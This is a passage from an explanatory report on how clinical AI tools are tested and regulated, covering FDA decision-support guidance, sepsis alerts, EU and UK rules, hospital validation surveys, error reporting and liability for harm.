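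The argument against waiting starts from the mistakes doctors make without AI. Sánchez cites estimates that each year about 12 million American adults, or 5% of those who see a doctor outside hospital, experience a diagnostic error, and that around 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled because of one. If a tool prevented even a small share of these errors, a delay of several years would lead to many deaths. The harm would be greater still in places where patients without access to an AI-assisted clinician often see no specialist at all.

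These figures are a good reason to test AI, but they don't show that any particular product would reduce the errors. The tool in Kenya reduced some mistakes but also gave harmful advice that clinicians often followed. A hospital can't use the number of mistakes doctors already make to work out which effect is larger.

Trials can also take so long that the software they test is outdated by the time the results are published. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026, when a newer version of Transpara already existed. Requiring a five-year trial for every new version would keep improvements from patients. Instead, a hospital could compare the new version with the tested one on stored scans, then track interval cancers after switching.

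Hospitals can also test a tool while they introduce it in stages. The Saudi hospitals introduced their alert on every ward within two years, and they learned whether it saved lives because they chose the order of the wards at random. Any hospital group that plans to install software in stages could do the same at little extra cost. This approach suits tools whose advice a clinician reviews, although the Kenyan results show that review prevents only some of the harm.

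The reasons for waiting are much stronger for a system that triages patients alone, because no clinician would be there to notice a dangerous case. A useful trial would have to include people like those the Boston study turned away, and a doctor would have to check every patient independently until the results were in.

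## What the law requires, and what hospitals check

American law also treats software differently if a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a monitor such as a heart tracing.
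- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a blood result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
- She can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

### Reviewing the basis

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It recommends that makers meet the last one by telling clinicians what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it, and on whom. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts for each patient and point out any missing data.

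None of this requires a readable model, and the recommendations are the same however complex or secret the software is. But one of the FDA's examples shows how an opaque product could fail. In the example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a woman's yearly mammogram. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the maker doesn't properly disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the patients in the data, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

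The maker of an opaque model could use Shapley values or another post hoc explanation to list those variables, but the explanation may be misleading. The guidance mentions testing whether clinicians can use the information, but not testing whether the information matches what the model computed.

The FDA also assumes that a clinician making an urgent decision can't review the basis for a recommendation, however clearly the software presents it. Software that used the Saudi sepsis score to raise an alarm would therefore count as a device in the United States, even though a nurse can work out the score in her head.

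### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician more than one option to avoid regulation. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that offers a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment.

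*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as exempt. That is slightly too strong, because the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules and could reverse that. National Law Review also points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide whether only one option was appropriate.

The FDA will also leave some risk scores unregulated, such as a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will regulate a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". This makes it unclear whether the FDA would regulate readmission scores, which resemble examples of both kinds.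 One of its unregulated examples estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, and one of its regulated examples predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital.

The table applies the conditions to three products.

| | Image reader | Sepsis alert | Language-model assistant for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids images and signals? | No | Yes, if it uses single readings; frequent ones may count as a pattern | Yes, if it reads the radiologist's report and not the scan |
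| Works from medical information? | No | Yes, with the same caveat | Yes, if its sources are reliable |
| Supports the decision without directing it? | Often not, because it names a disease | No, according to the FDA | Yes, if it offers options for the doctor to consider |
| Can the clinician review the basis? | Makes no difference here | No, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what it shows her and how urgent the decision is |
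| Result | Device | Device | Possibly exempt |

The assistant is the hardest to classify. The FDA lists summaries of patient records among the exempt functions, provided that the doctor can review their basis. She could check a summary if every statement linked to the relevant line in the chart, but the links can't reveal facts the summary omits. An assistant that accepts any question may also give routine advice in one reply and urgent advice in the next. A written chain of reasoning is weak evidence of the basis for an answer, since the model may have reached it another way.

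Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption at all, though under other policies the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone.

### What a cleared device has to show

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. For software that reads scans, the evidence is usually a test on stored scans with known diagnoses, sometimes with a study of how doctors perform when they use it. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, which sets the requirements for later products like it. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires more clinical evidence.

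Clearance therefore rarely shows that a device improves patients' health. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) cites an analysis in PLOS Digital Health, which found that researchers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for this. A device that measures nodule size may not need such a test, but clearance alone doesn't give a hospital the kind of evidence that the Swedish breast-screening trial provides.

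Makers can get approval for some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change the maker expects to make, how the maker will test the result, and what could go wrong. Suppose a firm wants to retrain its stroke software on images from a new scanner. Its plan might let it release the new version only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed set of 500 scans. If the new version passes, the firm doesn't have to apply again. The firm would normally need a new application to extend the software from adults to children, because that changes the software's intended use.

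These plans suit a company that controls its own model, but they work less well for a product built on another firm's language model, because that firm may change the model without asking. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, notes that the FDA has asked for views on this problem.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes language models. The agency is considering testing such products somewhat as medical boards test doctors, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A maker would first run its product through benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results on real or realistic patients. The level of proof required would depend on how independently the software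 acts and how badly a mistake could hurt someone.

The paper creates no new duties. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. The FDA has meanwhile given "breakthrough" status to two products that draft chest X-ray reports, one from Cognita and one from Aidoc. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this status helps a firm through the review but doesn't permit it to sell the product.

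### Why one sepsis tool has authorisation and another doesn't

In 2024 the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis with FDA authorisation, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. It combines data from the patient's record with blood tests for signs of infection and inflammation. Epic's sepsis model has spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, although the FDA's examples of medical devices include software that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm for sepsis.

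The accuracy figures don't suggest that the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore because it was more accurate. It had an AUROC of 0.81 in an outside test, while the second version of Epic's model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. These results aren't comparable, because the ImmunoScore test included only patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, and sepsis is harder to identify in that group.

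The better explanation is that Prenosis applied to the FDA, which has not publicly forced others to do so. *Bridging the gap*, by Corso, Kim and colleagues, traces how the American rules developed and concludes that hospitals know some of their software falls under the FDA's authority, but that unclear rules and light enforcement let them keep using it. Before 2024, hospitals across the country were using sepsis alerts even though the FDA had cleared none of those on sale, and there was no public record of the agency acting against a hospital for doing so.

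This arrangement puts a company that follows the guidance at a disadvantage, because it pays for studies and waits for a decision while a competitor sells a similar alert. Corso and colleagues want firms to disclose publicly which decision-support software they sell. They also want the FDA to discuss unclear cases with the firms and update its guidance. Their article analyses regulation, so it can't show whether cleared sepsis tools are safer for patients.

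### The label that is coming off

Another federal rule covered many risk scores that the FDA left alone. From January 2025, makers of certified record systems had to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what its known risks were. Makers also had to assess and manage those risks. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a fact sheet from ONC, the government's health IT office, encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and suppliers for the source attributes.

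In October 2026 ONC abolished both duties, with effect from 28 December. Developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). That is a weak reason for removing it, because even if nurses are too busy to read 31 facts about an alert, one analyst could read them before the hospital buys the software, and every nurse would benefit. Melissa Beebe's hospital could have used the facts to learn how often such alerts were wrong, though not why her patient's alert went off, since the facts described the model in general.

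Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters on the proposal feared it would shift work from suppliers to hospitals, and that suppliers might charge extra for features they had been required to include. ONC expects suppliers to spend their savings on new technology rather than cut prices. A large hospital group can probably insist on disclosure, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

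A separate rule from 2024 still requires health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use, whether those are simple scores or AI. Hospitals will find it harder to comply if suppliers stop disclosing what data their models use.

### Europe's two laws

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest class. Its class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence and quality system before the product goes on sale.

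The AI Act builds on this by treating an AI product as high-risk if it is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, which includes most clinical image readers and sepsis scores. The maker has to meet both laws but can use a single set of documents, and the same notified body can assess compliance with both.

The AI Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. The law doesn't require a readable model, and lawyers disagree about how much explanation the word "interpret" requires.

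The maker also has to make human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The hospital has to assign this role to people with the training and authority for it, and it has to monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties give a nurse the formal power to disagree with the system, but the experiments on clinicians' reviews show that she may not notice its errors.

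These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, they apply from 2 December 2027. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only the listed uses, so a patient triaged with AI might have that right when a woman whose mammogram was read by AI would not.

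The medical device rules already apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that imposes these duties directly, arguing that makers shouldn't face two overlapping sets of rules. Hospitals that rely on the device rules alone would still get a notified body's check, but those rules don't mention automation bias.

### Britain's Airlock

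The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, still relies largely on regulations written in 2002. Under them, makers can put some decision-support software in the lowest-risk class and certify it themselves. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Hospitals in England must also consider the safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160.

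The agency set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where the old rules don't fit. Companies bring real products and work out with the agency and the NHS what evidence would show that the products are safe. The first group included software that summarises radiology reports and a system that monitors other AI tools for signs that their performance is declining. Seven more products joined in a second round in 2025, among them software that writes clinical notes. Taking part doesn't give a company approval to sell its product.

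In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and researcher. The commission asked the public for evidence until 2 February 2026. Its questions included how to keep products safe after they go on sale, and how to divide responsibility between makers, health organisations and clinicians. The MHRA planned to base new rules on the commission's recommendations, due in 2026.

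### How many hospitals test their models

Much of the American system depends on hospitals doing their own checks. Paige Nong and colleagues examined a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and reported in Health Affairs that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests.

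ONC published higher figures for 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of that rise may be real, because the federal rule on disclosure was about to take effect. But the hospitals assessed themselves, and one could answer yes after a silent trial on thousands of patients or after a few hours of work in a spreadsheet. Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's second sepsis model, write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them first.

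The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that each hospital name the people responsible for AI, tell patients about its use when appropriate, protect their data, check tools for risk and bias, train staff, monitor performance and report safety problems confidentially. It is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. It also doesn't set a minimum accuracy for tools or the number of patients to test them on.

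### Counting the errors that happen

In August 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical errors, published a small survey answered by 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk (ECRI, 2026). In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

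With so few respondents, the 31% could be off by about eight percentage points through chance alone. A bigger problem is that people who have seen an AI error may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The figures also count people, so they don't give an error rate for any product. The 35% who weren't sure may be the most useful result, because it's these staff members' job to know.

ECRI announced at the same time that its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service it has run since 1972, would explicitly accept reports of AI errors. Staff can also report mistakes caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, replies to the sender and warns makers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a hazard.

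Such a scheme could reveal that the same summary tool keeps leaving out kidney failure at several hospitals, a pattern that a single hospital might miss. It can't show how often this happens, because ECRI doesn't know how many summaries were correct. It will also miss many silent failures, because a nurse who might report a ridiculous alert is unlikely to report one that never came unless someone later reviews the patient's case.

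US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices. That duty may not cover software that falls outside the device rules or whose status is unclear. ECRI notes that no central healthcare scheme tracks how often AI tools are wrong and how often the errors reach patients.

### Who answers for harm?

Suppose a sepsis alert fails to flag a patient, her nurse is reassured by the lack of a warning, and the patient dies after getting antibiotics hours late. In the United States, her family could sue the clinicians, the hospital or the alert's maker, but they would have to prove something different against each.

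A clinician is liable if she gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have given. She isn't negligent just because the model made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't excuse her if the patient was obviously ill. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it never tested the alert, or if it knew that staff had stopped making their usual checks.

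The case against the maker is harder. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so the family may not be able to use the rules on defective products. The maker can argue that a clinician was supposed to make the decision, and its contract may require the hospital to cover some of the cost. If the model is opaque, the family may also struggle to show what was wrong with it. Few such cases have reached a judgment, so it is uncertain how courts will divide the blame.

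Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because makers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in placing responsibility on someone other than their members. They are right about the training data and the design, which only the maker knows, but the hospital chooses the alarm threshold and decides who carries the phone that receives the alarms.

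The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, takes a more balanced position. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) reports that a related AMA framework for AI that performs clinical tasks would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework, which doesn't bind any court, would put most of the blame in the sepsis case on the hospital if it had ignored a warning from the maker, and on the maker if it had hidden poor test results.

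States have begun to pass their own laws. California has passed one that will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). A California nurse like Beebe might be able to cite the law when she doubts an alert, but it can't provide the time or information she needs to disagree.

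In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for an injured patient to bring a claim against the maker. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses.

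The directive also makes it easier for patients to bring claims over opaque products. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove that a product was defective or that the defect harmed her, she may only have to show that this is likely. The court can then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise. This gives makers a reason to keep good records of how an opaque model behaves. They also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control.

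The directive doesn't cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which national law still governs. But a hospital that substantially alters a product could be liable as if it were the maker. Using the supplier's tuning tool as instructed probably wouldn't count as a substantial alteration, but rewriting an AI assistant's standing instructions so that it recommends treatment might.

### Lighter or stricter rules?

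Supporters of lighter rules worry that strict ones could keep useful software out of hospitals. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that classifying advanced tools as devices could stop firms from building them into patients' records, where they might be most useful. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA who works there, also wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. A hospital that improves its own sepsis model every few months would find it very hard to apply to the FDA each time.

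Cooley objects more narrowly to the rule on urgent decisions, pointing out that doctors make such decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The concern is sound despite the poor citation, because clinicians in the Michigan experiment with deliberately biased models became much less accurate even though nobody was rushing them.

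Those who want stricter rules say the current ones require too little proof. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the critic of post hoc explanations, also wants oversight to extend beyond AI. In MIT News' *AI health should be regulated, don't forget about algorithms*, she argues that the 2024 rule on discrimination should also lead to fairer versions of the simple scores that doctors already use. A readable score can also treat a group of patients unfairly, and a law that covered only opaque models would not address this.

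Sudden, strict enforcement could do harm. Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients' risk poorly in Michigan, but patients in the Ohio trial got antibiotics sooner when staff received its alerts. If the FDA ordered hospitals to switch off every uncleared alert, some would lose alerts that work. Setting a deadline for makers to apply for clearance, and having hospitals publish their own results until then, would avoid this harm and still end the advantage of not applying.

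For generative AI, the FDA is considering a compromise between the two positions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. This could get helpful tools to patients years earlier, but patients' safety would then depend on someone noticing the errors. In ECRI's survey, a third of the people responsible for safety couldn't say whether they had seen one.
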